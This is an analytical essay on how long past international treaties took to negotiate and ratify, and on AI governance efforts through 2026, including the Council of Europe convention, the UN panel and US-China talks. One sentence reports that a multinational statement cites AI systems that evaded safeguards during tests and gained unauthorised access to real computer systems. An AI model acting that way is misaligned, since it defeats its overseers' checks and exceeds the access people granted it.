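American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July 1963 and agreed on the Partial Test Ban ten days later. It took effect 87 days after the meeting opened. But the three governments had been arguing about a test ban since 1958. They had wanted to ban every test, and according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the Soviet Union and others objected to the proposed verification. By early 1963 the United States was asking for seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union would allow at most three. The negotiators in Moscow were able to agree quickly because they avoided this dispute by permitting underground tests, the only ones that were hard to detect from a distance.

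The time it took to agree the High Seas Treaty, which protects marine life outside national waters, can also be counted in two ways. The United Nations describes the treaty as the result of nearly 20 years of discussion: an informal meeting in 2004, a working group that met nine times between 2006 and 2015, two years of a preparatory committee, and a conference from 2018 to 2023. For much of that period, some governments, including the American one, doubted that the world needed a new treaty. Governments were not bargaining over a text in those years, but the later conference could not have started without first settling whether a treaty was needed.

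Ratification then went quickly. The treaty opened for signature on 20 September 2023 and reached the required 60 ratifications on 19 September 2025, according to High Seas Alliance's *High Seas Treaty Ratification Tracker*. It entered into force on 17 January 2026, and High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026) reported the hundredth party that September. The first conference of its members is due in January 2027. They cannot approve a protected area before the second conference, because they have yet to set up the scientific body that reviews proposals, as The Independent's *What is the High Seas Treaty?* explains. The treaty may therefore be in force for some time before it changes anything at sea.

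The right count for AI depends on how much of the preliminary debate has already happened. Governments have held summits on AI safety since November 2023, so some of it may be over. But they have not yet decided whether they want a treaty that limits frontier AI, and the high seas working group took nine years to answer the equivalent question about its own treaty.

### The attempts that left no treaty

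A list of treaties leaves out most of the failures. Including the three unfinished or failed cases raises the median of the thirteen from 4.9 years to between 5.3 and 7.4, depending on when the Pandemic Agreement takes effect. Even that is too low, because the list contains only famous attempts. Diplomats in Geneva agreed in March 1995 on a mandate to negotiate an end to the production of nuclear material for bombs, and they still have no text. A 1960 conference on the law of the sea also ended without an agreement. According to the Commonwealth, a proposal for a six-mile territorial sea and a further six-mile fishing zone fell one vote short of the required two-thirds.

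The Baruch Plan was the attempt most like a treaty on superintelligence. In June 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear activity and punish violators, with no country able to veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. In December a UN commission endorsed the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go further without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union believed the agreement would keep it behind the United States, and it tested its own bomb in 1949.

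Larger datasets have the same gap. The political scientist Simonelli measured the time from the first written proposal to signature for multilateral agreements since 1945. The mean was 2.9 years overall and 3.2 years for security agreements proposed by a great power. Both figures leave out proposals that were never signed, and neither includes the time from signature to ratification.

States can join a treaty quickly when they have nothing to give up, so the speed of ratification is a poor guide to a treaty's importance. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) entered into force in January 2021, a little over three years after it opened for signature. In Asia, 73 per cent of states have joined, signed or otherwise support it, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW*, but the region's five nuclear-armed states oppose it.

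### The ozone layer and the test ban

The Montreal Protocol and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty both had a narrow subject and wide support, and negotiators finished the text of each in under three years. The Protocol took effect 15 months later, but the test ban is still not in force after 30 years.

Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Governments began talks in 1982 and adopted a convention in Vienna in March 1985, which committed them to little more than research and cooperation. Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. Negotiations on binding limits began in December 1986 and ended in Montreal in September 1987, before scientists had established that CFCs were causing the thinning. The resulting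 treaty required countries to freeze their consumption of the main gases and halve it by the end of the century.

Several things made the Montreal Protocol easy to accept. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs. The largest, the American firm DuPont, had resisted limits but began to support them in 1986, when it expected that it could sell replacements. Developing countries received ten extra years to comply. The US Senate approved the protocol by 83 votes to none.

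The rule for entry into force also helped. The Protocol could take effect once any eleven states had joined, provided that together they accounted for two-thirds of world consumption. This ensured that big consumers would take part but did not require any particular one, so a government that hesitated could not be sure the others would wait.

The test ban's central duty is even simpler. As reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), it fills two short paragraphs, which prohibit states from carrying out nuclear explosions or helping anyone else to do so. The trouble came from the requirement that 44 listed states all ratify the treaty before it takes effect. The list consists of participants in the negotiations that had nuclear power or research reactors. Britain, China and Russia insisted on a rule that would include India,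 Pakistan and Israel. India announced in June 1996 that it would not sign, and then blocked the text in Geneva, where every participant had to agree. Supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3, but the treaty still required India's ratification.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, so each of them can block it, and several later did. According to the Arms Control Association, the US Senate refused its consent on 13 October 1999, and President Obama promised to try again but never did. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position. The last of the 44 to ratify was Indonesia, in February 2012, according to Global Issues' *UN chief appeals for countries to sign nuclear test-ban treaty* (2021). Because Russia withdrew, the treaty is now one ratification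 further from taking effect than it was in 2012. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* lists 178 ratifications, including 35 of the required 44. The missing states are China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States.

Conferences urging the holdout states to ratify the test ban treaty have achieved little. UNODA's *History of the Treaty* lists thirteen between 1999 and 2023. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, was still pressing these states at the end of August 2026 and warned that one country's test could set off others.

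The treaty has 178 ratifications and would have taken effect long ago if it had required a set number of ratifications instead of ratification by named states. It would then bind 178 countries, most of which never intended to test. China and Russia wanted to avoid this because they would have had to stop testing while India remained free to continue. The drafters of an AI treaty would also have to decide whether to require ratification by China and the United States.

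The long wait has done less damage than the treaty's legal status suggests. Signatory states set up a preparatory commission in November 1996, and it runs what CTBTO (2026) calls a "globe-spanning verification system" to detect explosions. Only North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon since 1998. But the commission cannot send inspectors to a suspicious site until the treaty enters into force. An AI treaty would be weakened more by a lack of inspections, because sensors can detect a large explosion from another continent but could not show what a data centre was training.

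### What the fast treaties had in common

Writers on treaties often say that treaties are faster when few parties are essential, the subject is narrow, there is a substitute for whatever the treaty restricts, compliance is easy to verify, or there has been a recent shock. Seven of the cases allow a rough test of these explanations, though classifying them involves some judgement.

| Treaty | Years | Essential parties | Subject | Substitute | Verification | Recent shock |
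|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 2.1 | A few large consumers | Eight chemicals | Nearly ready | Fairly easy | Antarctic ozone loss |
| Ottawa landmine ban | 2.4 | None | One weapon | Other weapons | Weak, mostly states' own reports | None |
| Partial Test Ban | 4.9 | Three | One activity | Underground tests | Easy | Cuban missile crisis |
| START I | 12.4 | Two | Many kinds of weapon | None | Hard | None |
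| Chemical Weapons Convention | 17.1 | None | One class of weapon | Other weapons | Hard | Gas attacks in the 1980s |
| Pandemic Agreement | 4.8 so far | None | Very broad | None | Hard | Covid-19 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban | 32.9 so far | 44 | One activity | Simulations, for some states | Fairly hard | French and Chinese tests |

Every feature associated with faster treaties has an exception. START I needed only two governments to agree, yet it followed nine years of intermittent negotiation, according to MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The test ban was slow despite its very narrow subject. The landmine ban was agreed quickly, with weak verification and no single disaster behind it. Covid-19 killed millions of people, but it has not yet produced a treaty that is open for signature.

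Shocks seem to help when a workable deal is close. Finke recalls that President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would have led to nuclear war at one in three or more. The Partial Test Ban followed within a year, but this was because leaving out underground tests was already an option. For the pandemic, no similar compromise was available, since poorer countries wanted a guaranteed share of vaccines and richer ones did not want to give it.

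No government able to stop the fast treaties badly wanted to keep what they banned. The makers of CFCs expected to sell substitutes. The Partial Test Ban Treaty let its three founders keep developing nuclear weapons through underground tests. Canada, which led the landmine talks, invited only countries willing to accept a ban, and the United States, Russia and China stayed out. A 1995 conference in Vienna failed to agree on banning landmines, which many armies used, but did agree to ban lasers designed to blind soldiers, which no army yet relied on.

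On this account, AI looks like a slow case. The treaty would need agreement between two governments that each regard frontier AI as a source of power over the other. A ban on superintelligence alone would look more like the laser ban, because nobody has superintelligence yet. But a workable ban must also restrict the training runs that lead to it, which the companies and their governments want to keep. Specialised systems and existing models could serve as substitutes for some uses, though probably not for military advantage.

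### Legal devices that save time

*A framework convention with later protocols* lets states agree on the easy part first. The ozone treaties are the best precedent, but an untypical one. The Montreal Protocol entered into force little more than three months after its parent convention. By comparison, Villalobos and Maas note in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement entered into force 11 and 22 years after the framework convention on climate change, and that two protocols on biodiversity took 10 and 21 years. They cite the lawyer Nele Matz-Lück, who explains that states choose a framework because they are already deadlocked, so the protocols are bound to be difficult. They propose a hybrid treaty for AI, with firm duties wherever states already agree and a list of protocols that members must negotiate by fixed dates. This may save time later, but each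 firm duty gives states more to negotiate before anyone signs.

Negotiators of the Pandemic Agreement postponed its hardest question, which is how countries that share samples of dangerous germs will receive a share of the resulting vaccines and drugs. This did not save time, because no state can sign the agreement until the World Health Assembly adopts an annex on that question, under the Assembly's adopting resolution (World Health Assembly, 2025). In the ozone case, by contrast, states could join the convention while they were still arguing about the protocol. Negotiators missed their first deadline for the annex, and WHO (2026) announced on 1 May that they needed longer. According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, richer countries want users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences, which would make it very hard to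 hold a drug company to any obligation in return. The Assembly then extended the talks, as PAHO, the health organisation for the Americas, explains, and the target is now May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*. The agreement will then need sixty ratifications. The United States, which has many of the largest drug companies, took no part in the final negotiations on the main text, as CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* reported.

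Under *provisional application*, governments apply a treaty before ratifying it. Governments finished the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade in October 1947, began applying it provisionally in January 1948, and continued to do so for 47 years. In exchange, they accepted a clause that let each government keep existing laws that conflicted with much of the agreement. Provisional application can also bind a government more tightly than it expected. Russia signed a treaty on energy investment in 1994 and never ratified it, but in 2014 arbitrators held that it had applied the treaty provisionally and ordered it to pay the former owners of the oil company Yukos about $50 billion. Finance ministries will remember that ruling if someone proposes provisional limits on AI.

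*A small founding group* can start a treaty without waiting for every country. Three countries wrote the Partial Test Ban and then opened it to the rest. France and China refused to join and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The landmine ban needed ratification by any 40 states to take effect. It spread to more than 160, but members' willingness to give up mines depended partly on feeling safe from countries that hadn't joined, and five members that border Russia left between December 2025 and February 2026. For frontier AI, two founding countries would include most of the leading developers, so this approach is unusually attractive if those two can agree.

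An American president can make an executive agreement without finding 67 votes in the Senate. Ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress approved the first US-Soviet limits on long-range missile launchers, which took effect in October 1972, just over four months after signature. Obama accepted the Paris Agreement in 2016 without a vote in Congress. President Trump pulled the United States out during his first term and again in his second, as Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* recounts. Obama could accept Paris without a vote partly because it demanded so little of states, which set their own emissions targets and have no legal duty to meet them. An AI agreement that restricted the armed forces would be harder to accept without a vote, because an American statute requires a treaty or an act of Congress for any militarily significant limit on them. Other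 governments would also want to know whether the next president could cancel the deal, and a Senate vote would reassure them more than an executive agreement would, though not fully.

*Tacit acceptance* speeds up amendments by treating silence as consent. Under the 1960 convention on safety at sea, two-thirds of the members had to accept each amendment, and the changes adopted between 1966 and 1973 never took effect. The 1974 version brings technical amendments into force on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the members, or from members with at least half of the world's merchant shipping. Under this rule, new security measures for ships and ports adopted in December 2002 were in force by July 2004. The Montreal Protocol goes further by letting a qualified majority speed up the cuts for chemicals already on its list, and the faster cuts bind every member after six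 months. The drawback is that a country may acquire a new duty that its parliament has never discussed. Tacit acceptance also does not speed up the original treaty, which every state must still choose to join.

*A binding resolution of the UN Security Council* is the quickest route. The Council adopted Resolution 1373 on 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington. It ordered every state to make financing terrorism a crime and to freeze terrorists' money. A treaty on the same subject had been open for signature since January 2000, but only four states had ratified it. All UN members accepted the Council's authority when they joined, but many objected to 15 governments writing general laws for the rest, and some have been slow to comply. The United States and China each hold a veto, so the Council could not force either into an AI agreement. If the two reached a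 deal and Britain, France and Russia did not block it, the Council could extend it to every other country within days.

The framework convention keeps everyone's consent and delays the substantive commitments. Most of the other devices save time by removing someone's say, so citizens could fairly complain that nobody consulted them.

### Treaty time and AI time

Finke (2026) estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The median treaty in the table took eight times that long, and even the Montreal Protocol took more than three times as long. The fastest plan he cites for a one-gigawatt frontier data centre allows 12 months, so a government that doubted the talks could build a new site, or several in succession, before the negotiators finished.

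Better training methods also weaken any treaty that sets a fixed limit on computing. At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues use, the same amount of computing achieves roughly three times as much each year. That is a factor of about 10 over the 2.1 years the Montreal Protocol took, and more than 200 over 4.9 years. Progress could slow, but negotiators would be unwise to rely on that. The first draft must either set a very low limit or make the limit easy to lower later, which is a good use for tacit acceptance.

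The pandemic talks opened nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the resulting agreement is still not open for signature. The Council of Europe's AI convention took only 18 months to negotiate, according to The Loop, but it does not limit which AI systems anyone may train.

An informal halt during the talks would protect against some of this. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear tests in November 1958, soon after their negotiations opened, without a treaty requiring it. The halt lasted nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing with little warning, after preparations that the others had not detected. Within two months it had exploded the largest bomb ever built. A pause in AI training could begin just as quickly. Without inspections it would also be easy to end in secret, and the side that kept its engineers ready would gain from ending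 it first.

### A forecast from 2023

In 2023, Oliver Guest, a researcher on AI governance, estimated that the United States and China would need about four years to agree on limits for risky training runs, with a 90 per cent range of two to eight years. He counted from the point when alarm about extreme risks has spread so far among officials and the public that drastic measures become possible. This is a little earlier than the start of serious talks, from which the four years are often quoted as running until signature. The estimate also assumes that the two governments respond to the alarm by negotiating in earnest. He put the chance of such negotiations at about 40 per cent, even given that alarm and a determined campaign for an agreement.

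Guest started from the average time it took to reach five groups of past agreements. Strategic arms deals between Washington and Moscow took 3.4 years, the first agreements on major categories of nuclear weapon took 3.9, and richer countries' inspection agreements with the IAEA took 9.4. The other two groups, which came from Simonelli, took 2.9 and 3.2 years. Guest weighted the five averages by relevance to get 4.5 years, then reduced this to four, mainly because he expected frightened governments to hurry.

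The inspection agreements carry less than a quarter of the weight but account for over two-fifths of the 4.5-year average. They also measure something different, the time between joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty and having an inspection agreement in force. Without them, the average falls to 3.3 years. Leaving out failures has the opposite effect, making the average too low. It is unclear which error is larger, and the width of his range is probably the most reliable part of the forecast.

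Guest also thought it 70 per cent likely that an agreement would be in force, or that states would mostly be following it, within six months of signature. Nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow have a mixed record on this measure. The 1972 limits on launchers entered into force four months after signature and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles after just under six, but New START took ten months and START I took more than three years, during which the Soviet Union dissolved. SALT II and START II never entered into force, though both sides largely respected SALT II for several years, the kind of informal compliance that Guest's estimate includes.

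*How long will reaching a risk awareness moment and charts* suggests a more optimistic estimate of one to two years if governments first agree in principle and settle the details afterwards. It still treats Guest's four years as the better guide, and it estimates that arranging the first inspections would take about another six months.

By December 2026 the American and Chinese governments had discussed AI several times but had not begun to negotiate limits on training. Guest's forecast was conditional on such negotiations, so it has not yet been tested. In 2023 Guest thought that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had already brought the necessary alarm closer. If the forecast period had started then, his central estimate for signing a treaty would fall in 2027, leaving the two governments about a year. The ozone negotiators took nine months, and they had far less at stake. If the period started in December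 2026, the treaty would be signed around the end of 2030, with a range from the end of 2028 to the end of 2034.

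## What AI treaty negotiations have produced so far

Governments have so far finished one binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which opened for signature in September 2024. The treaty does not give anyone the power to permit or forbid a training run, and neither do three later developments. The United Nations has created a scientific panel and a forum for debate, leaders and ministers from twenty countries have called for steps towards a new international institution, and the American and Chinese presidents have agreed to a dialogue.

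### A treaty about how governments use AI

The Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union, has 46 member states and is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. It lets countries outside Europe join many of its treaties, sometimes long after they were drafted. The Council's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) records that Papua New Guinea joined its convention on cybercrime in May 2026, more than 24 years after it opened for signature.

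The AI convention applies existing human rights to AI and creates no new ones. For example, if a city in a country that has joined uses an AI system to reject housing applications, a rejected applicant must be able to learn enough about the system to challenge the decision, and must have an authority to complain to. According to the Council of Europe, parties must also assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights and democracy, and their authorities must be able to ban particular uses. The convention mainly covers using AI systems to make decisions, rather than building or releasing them, because it excludes research and development unless testing a system might interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

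The fullest account of the talks is Hoxtell's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025), which the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin reissued in March 2026. It draws on treaty documents and seven interviews, so parts of it rely on one or two people's recollections.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | The Council's ministers make AI a priority |
| September 2019 | A committee starts to study whether a treaty is feasible |
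| December 2020 | The committee recommends a binding treaty |
| June 2022 | The ministers authorise negotiations |
| November 2022 | EU governments authorise the European Commission to negotiate for them |
| Spring 2023 | Serious bargaining begins |
| March 2024 | Negotiators finish the text |
| May 2024 | The ministers adopt it |
| September 2024 | The treaty opens for signature |
| May 2026 | The EU ratifies |

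Serious bargaining took only about a year, but governments had already spent almost three years deciding whether they wanted a binding treaty and what it might contain. The high seas working group had done much the same over a longer period.

Part of the delay in 2022 came from European Commission officials, who deliberately slowed the talks until they had their negotiating mandate. The EU was still writing its AI Act, a law that regulates AI throughout its market, and did not want to accept a treaty that conflicted with it.

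Every member state could vote. The observers were the EU, Canada, Japan, Mexico, the Holy See, the United States and six other states, including Australia, Israel and Uruguay. China, India and Russia were absent. The United States and the European Commission dominated the talks, although the United States had no vote. The Commission spoke for the 27 EU countries, all of which could vote.

### What each side gave up

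Negotiators could write a strict treaty for a few countries or a loose one for many. The Commission and many EU governments, including those of Germany, France and Spain, preferred the loose one. They could accept this because the AI Act would bind them regardless of the treaty's terms. Hoxtell judges the main compromises by their effect on the treaty's durability, effectiveness and democratic quality.

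| Compromise | What it bought | What it cost |
|---|---|---|
| Broad principles in place of detailed rules | A text that suits many legal systems and should age slowly | Countries may apply it very differently |
| Each country chooses how to treat private companies | The American signature, and an easier decision for Britain, Canada and Japan | Weak coverage of the firms that build most AI |
| No duty to cover national security | The EU's agreement | Some of the uses that most endanger rights |
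| Drafting by governments alone | Speed and franker bargaining | Public scrutiny, and some of the treaty's legitimacy |

One of the most bitter disputes was over whether the treaty should cover companies. The Commission wanted it to cover them unless a country opted out. The United States would accept binding rules only for public bodies and firms working on their behalf, and wanted any wider coverage to be optional. Congress had passed no general law on AI companies, and the president could not impose one alone. The United States therefore had what Putnam calls a small win-set, meaning that few possible agreements could win approval at home, so its negotiators could credibly say they could sign nothing stronger, and they largely got their way.

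The final text requires each country to declare whether it will apply the convention's principles directly to private companies or take other measures that fit the treaty's purpose. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces three declarations. Norway will apply the principles directly, the EU will do so through the AI Act, and Ukraine chose to take other measures. NGOs had argued that most of the danger to human rights comes from the private sector, so a treaty that excluded it would be little more than symbolic.

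The Europeans made this concession to get the United States to take part. The United States signed on the first day, under President Biden, but Hoxtell considers ratification highly unlikely under President Trump. The text remains weak even if the United States never ratifies it. Europeans lose little from this, since the AI Act covers companies in the EU, but people lose more in countries that have no such law and choose the looser option.

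The two sides swapped positions on national security. The United States wanted the treaty to cover it, but the Commission had no mandate to agree, because EU governments keep control of their own security. An NGO representative told Hoxtell that the Americans wanted to make the treaty unacceptable to governments such as China's, which would not put their security services under human rights rules. This motive is plausible, but the account is second-hand. The United States eventually gave way. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, though those activities must still respect international law, and national defence is outside the treaty altogether. The convention applies if a police force uses face recognition to catch shoplifters, but a government may say that it does not apply if an intelligence service uses the same software to follow protesters.

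NGOs could do little about either compromise. Only organisations with observer status could attend, and every member state had to consent to a new observer. The 68 representatives of civil society, universities and business who took part could speak in plenary meetings, but governments wrote the text in a drafting group that excluded them. The group's documents were confidential, so NGOs could not consult their own members about them, and they had little time to comment on the drafts they did receive. Governments defended the closed group by saying that it was faster and that leaks had been complicating the talks. The Commission had at first favoured open drafting, but gave in to Britain, the United States and some EU governments. NGOs did win one important clause, which requires countries to assess the effects of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

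Company representatives had much less to complain about. Their attendance dropped considerably after the July 2023 draft, once they could see that the treaty would put no new duties on them directly.

Nobody has measured how much time the closed drafting saved. The delay Hoxtell documents best is the Commission's wait for its mandate, which open drafting would hardly have lengthened. Even if open drafting had added a few months, ratification has since taken much longer than that.

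### One ratification in two years

The convention enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe. In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatures and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The Council of Europe's record confirms that date. Some websites have reported more ratifications. An update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) listed Britain, France and Norway as having ratified and gave 1 November 2025 as the date of entry into force. None of the three has ratified the convention, and France has not signed it separately from the EU.

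The EU took 20 months to ratify, although no other signatory had less to change. The Commission proposed ratification in June 2025. The European Parliament consented on 11 March 2026 (CADE, *European Parliament backs EU accession to Council of Europe AI convention*, 2026), by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). EU governments took the final decision on 21 April (Council of the European Union, *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080*, 2026).

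The other signatories have been slower still. Assuming an average delay of four years, the earlier calculation of waiting times predicts that about seven of the 21 would have ratified by late October, but only one had. The estimate is slightly too high because no parliament can ratify in the first few weeks, though this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Governments may be waiting for one another, or may see no urgency in a treaty that requires so little of them.

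The counting rule makes the threshold harder to reach. The EU countries make up 27 of the Council of Europe's 46 members, but their joint ratification counts as one, and it does not count toward the three required from members because the EU itself is not a member. Unless EU countries sign individually, those three must come from 15 signatories, among them Norway, Switzerland, Britain and San Marino. This condition is still far easier to meet than the test ban's, because no single country can block it. The treaty takes effect at least three months after the fifth ratification, so even if four more signatories ratified before the end of December, it would not take effect until April 2027.

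Those that ratify the convention early will gain some influence, because they'll set the rules for the conference that oversees it. The conference can also adopt protocols, which could in principle add stricter duties later. Hoxtell still thinks the convention is unlikely to become the main global framework for AI, and that it risks being a purely European instrument without major countries outside Europe.

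### The United Nations panel and the votes

The United Nations has wider membership but has asked for much less. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 experts to assess research, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where states and others would discuss that research and AI policy. Neither can bind a government. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the text passed by consensus. At the same meeting, the United States demanded a vote on a routine resolution about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it, but it did not demand a vote on the AI resolution.

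That tolerance ended less than six months later, when the Assembly met on 12 February 2026 to appoint the panel's members. The United States asked for a recorded vote, and the appointments passed by 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 2026). Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because it objected to the expert Russia had nominated. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk (2026).

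States that agreed on the panel wanted different things from it. China asked it to treat capacity-building, or helping poorer countries develop and use AI, as a core issue. Britain was more concerned with how the experts would handle evidence and disagreements, and asked them to publish their procedures. The 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, serve until February 2029 and are to report every year.

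The panel's co-chairs answered questions from the Assembly in June, when the EU (2026) was still awaiting their first report. The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The EU's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) called it the first meeting dedicated to AI governance for all UN members. Although the discussion was non-binding, it took place about ten months after the decision to hold it.

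In November Russia proposed a resolution to support the panel and the Dialogue. The General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved it on 24 November by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026). The Russian news site Nakanune (2026) lists Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar among those in favour. The full Assembly is due to consider it in December.

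The resolution opposes a monopoly of AI by a few countries and companies and calls for wider access for developing countries, according to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026). It would not limit anyone's AI development, and it excludes military uses, which diplomats discuss elsewhere. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said that Western governments objected most to the parts on sharing technology and development aid. He accused them of using pretexts to delay decisions. Sputnik is Russian state media and Chumakov was promoting his own text, so this is a partial account of why 57 countries voted no.

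The sponsor may have mattered as much as the content. In July 2024 the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution that also asked for wider access to AI for developing countries, and 140 states backed it, according to the newspaper Vedomosti (2026). Just over half as many backed Russia's text. It won 58 per cent of the vote, excluding abstentions, which is enough for a committee resolution but less than the two-thirds that treaty conferences usually require.

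### Proposals from Finland, Norway and Singapore

A group of governments outside the two leading AI powers has come closer to asking for an international decision on frontier models. On 21 September 2026 the president of Finland and the prime ministers of Finland and Norway published a short statement with leaders and ministers from 18 other countries and the president of the European Commission. The full text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories cite AI systems that had recently evaded safeguards during tests and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

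They want companies to write transparent safety procedures, including mandatory tests before deployment, and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to develop common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure countries in every region have access to expertise. They also want UN members to build on existing bodies and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, make verification possible and convene states when AI passes a capability threshold.

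The other 18 countries on the original list were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea were not on the original list, but the statement remained open for others to endorse. The Netherlands may be the signatory with the most leverage, because of its chip-making machines.

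Garekar described the statement as a call for binding international oversight, but it commits no country to anything and only calls for UN members to explore the new institution. The institution's power to convene states would also be much weaker than a power to authorise models. If a company's new model proved able to design its own successor, and this was one of the agreed thresholds, the institution would call a meeting, but nothing in the proposal would stop the company from continuing before the meeting took place. On the scale of Ovadya and colleagues, the plan has the automatic start of Level 4 but lacks the binding result of Level 3.

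Another weakness is that a model crosses a threshold only after somebody has trained it. A meeting called at that point could affect the model's release and use but could not prevent its creation. States could partly fix this by setting the threshold well below the level of ability that worries them, but they would then meet more often, and over models that turned out to be harmless.

The proposal still has an advantage over a fixed treaty limit, because governments could wait to decide what to do about future systems until one appeared and they had evidence about it. For now, they would only have to agree to meet when that happened, which reluctant governments might accept.

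Five days later Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, was also cautious when he raised the idea of a framework convention in the General Assembly. By Garekar's account, he asked states to explore every option, including a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards", and said they might also need an institution to do for AI some of what existing agencies do for other technologies. His examples were the International Telecommunication Union and the IAEA. The telecommunications union mostly sets standards for telephone and data networks, which countries follow because their networks would not connect otherwise, while the IAEA inspects nuclear sites to check that governments are not cheating. Balakrishnan did not choose between these models, although the choice largely determines how hard the treaty would be to negotiate.

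He insisted that any lasting arrangement give every country a meaningful stake, including those without advanced models, great wealth or large armies. In his speech to the Assembly, Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also called for a common legal framework.

### What Washington and Beijing say they want

In February 2026 the United States objected to the panel and the Dialogue, partly on legal grounds. Its delegate called them a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to regulate or stifle technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition in this century. According to Shorouk, she added that the United States would not hand authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and would work with like-minded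 countries instead. She also complained that the choice of panel members had been opaque.

The argument about authoritarian influence is a better objection to some future global regulator than to the panel the delegate was voting on. The panel only writes reports, which the United States could ignore. In the General Assembly, governments that voters cannot remove have the same vote as democracies, so they would have the same say over any regulator the Assembly controlled.

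The American position was much the same in September, when the Security Council discussed AI. The Russian technology site CNews (2026) reported that the US representative firmly rejected global governance of AI and the transfer of responsibility to international organisations. Trump told the UN that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else, and intended to stay ahead.

At the same meeting, China's representative, Fu Cong, called for restrictions on AI and close cooperation on safety. He said the opposite view would serve attempts by some major powers to preserve their technological superiority through monopoly and "digital hegemony". China also voted for Russia's resolution, which affirms a central role for the United Nations in global discussion of AI, according to 72news (2026). China's own 2024 resolution referred to equality, mutual benefit and fairness.

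Neither resolution would have required China to limit a training run, so its votes do not show whether it would accept limits. Supporting the resolutions also suits China's position in the AI race, since a principle against monopolising AI would mainly disadvantage the country in the lead. China's support could still be sincere, because poorer countries have good reasons to want access to AI and China may share their view of American dominance. Accepting foreign inspectors in its data centres would be better evidence that China is willing to accept limits.

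### The agreement to talk

The two governments have been readier to deal with each other directly. At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington on 25 September 2026, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. Their announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's name for all AI, while China's State Council called them an "AI Dialogue". Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports the American claim that the leaders had agreed to say "SI", a term that China's announcement did not use. The White House also said the next exchange would take place by November, while the State Council said it would be in November.

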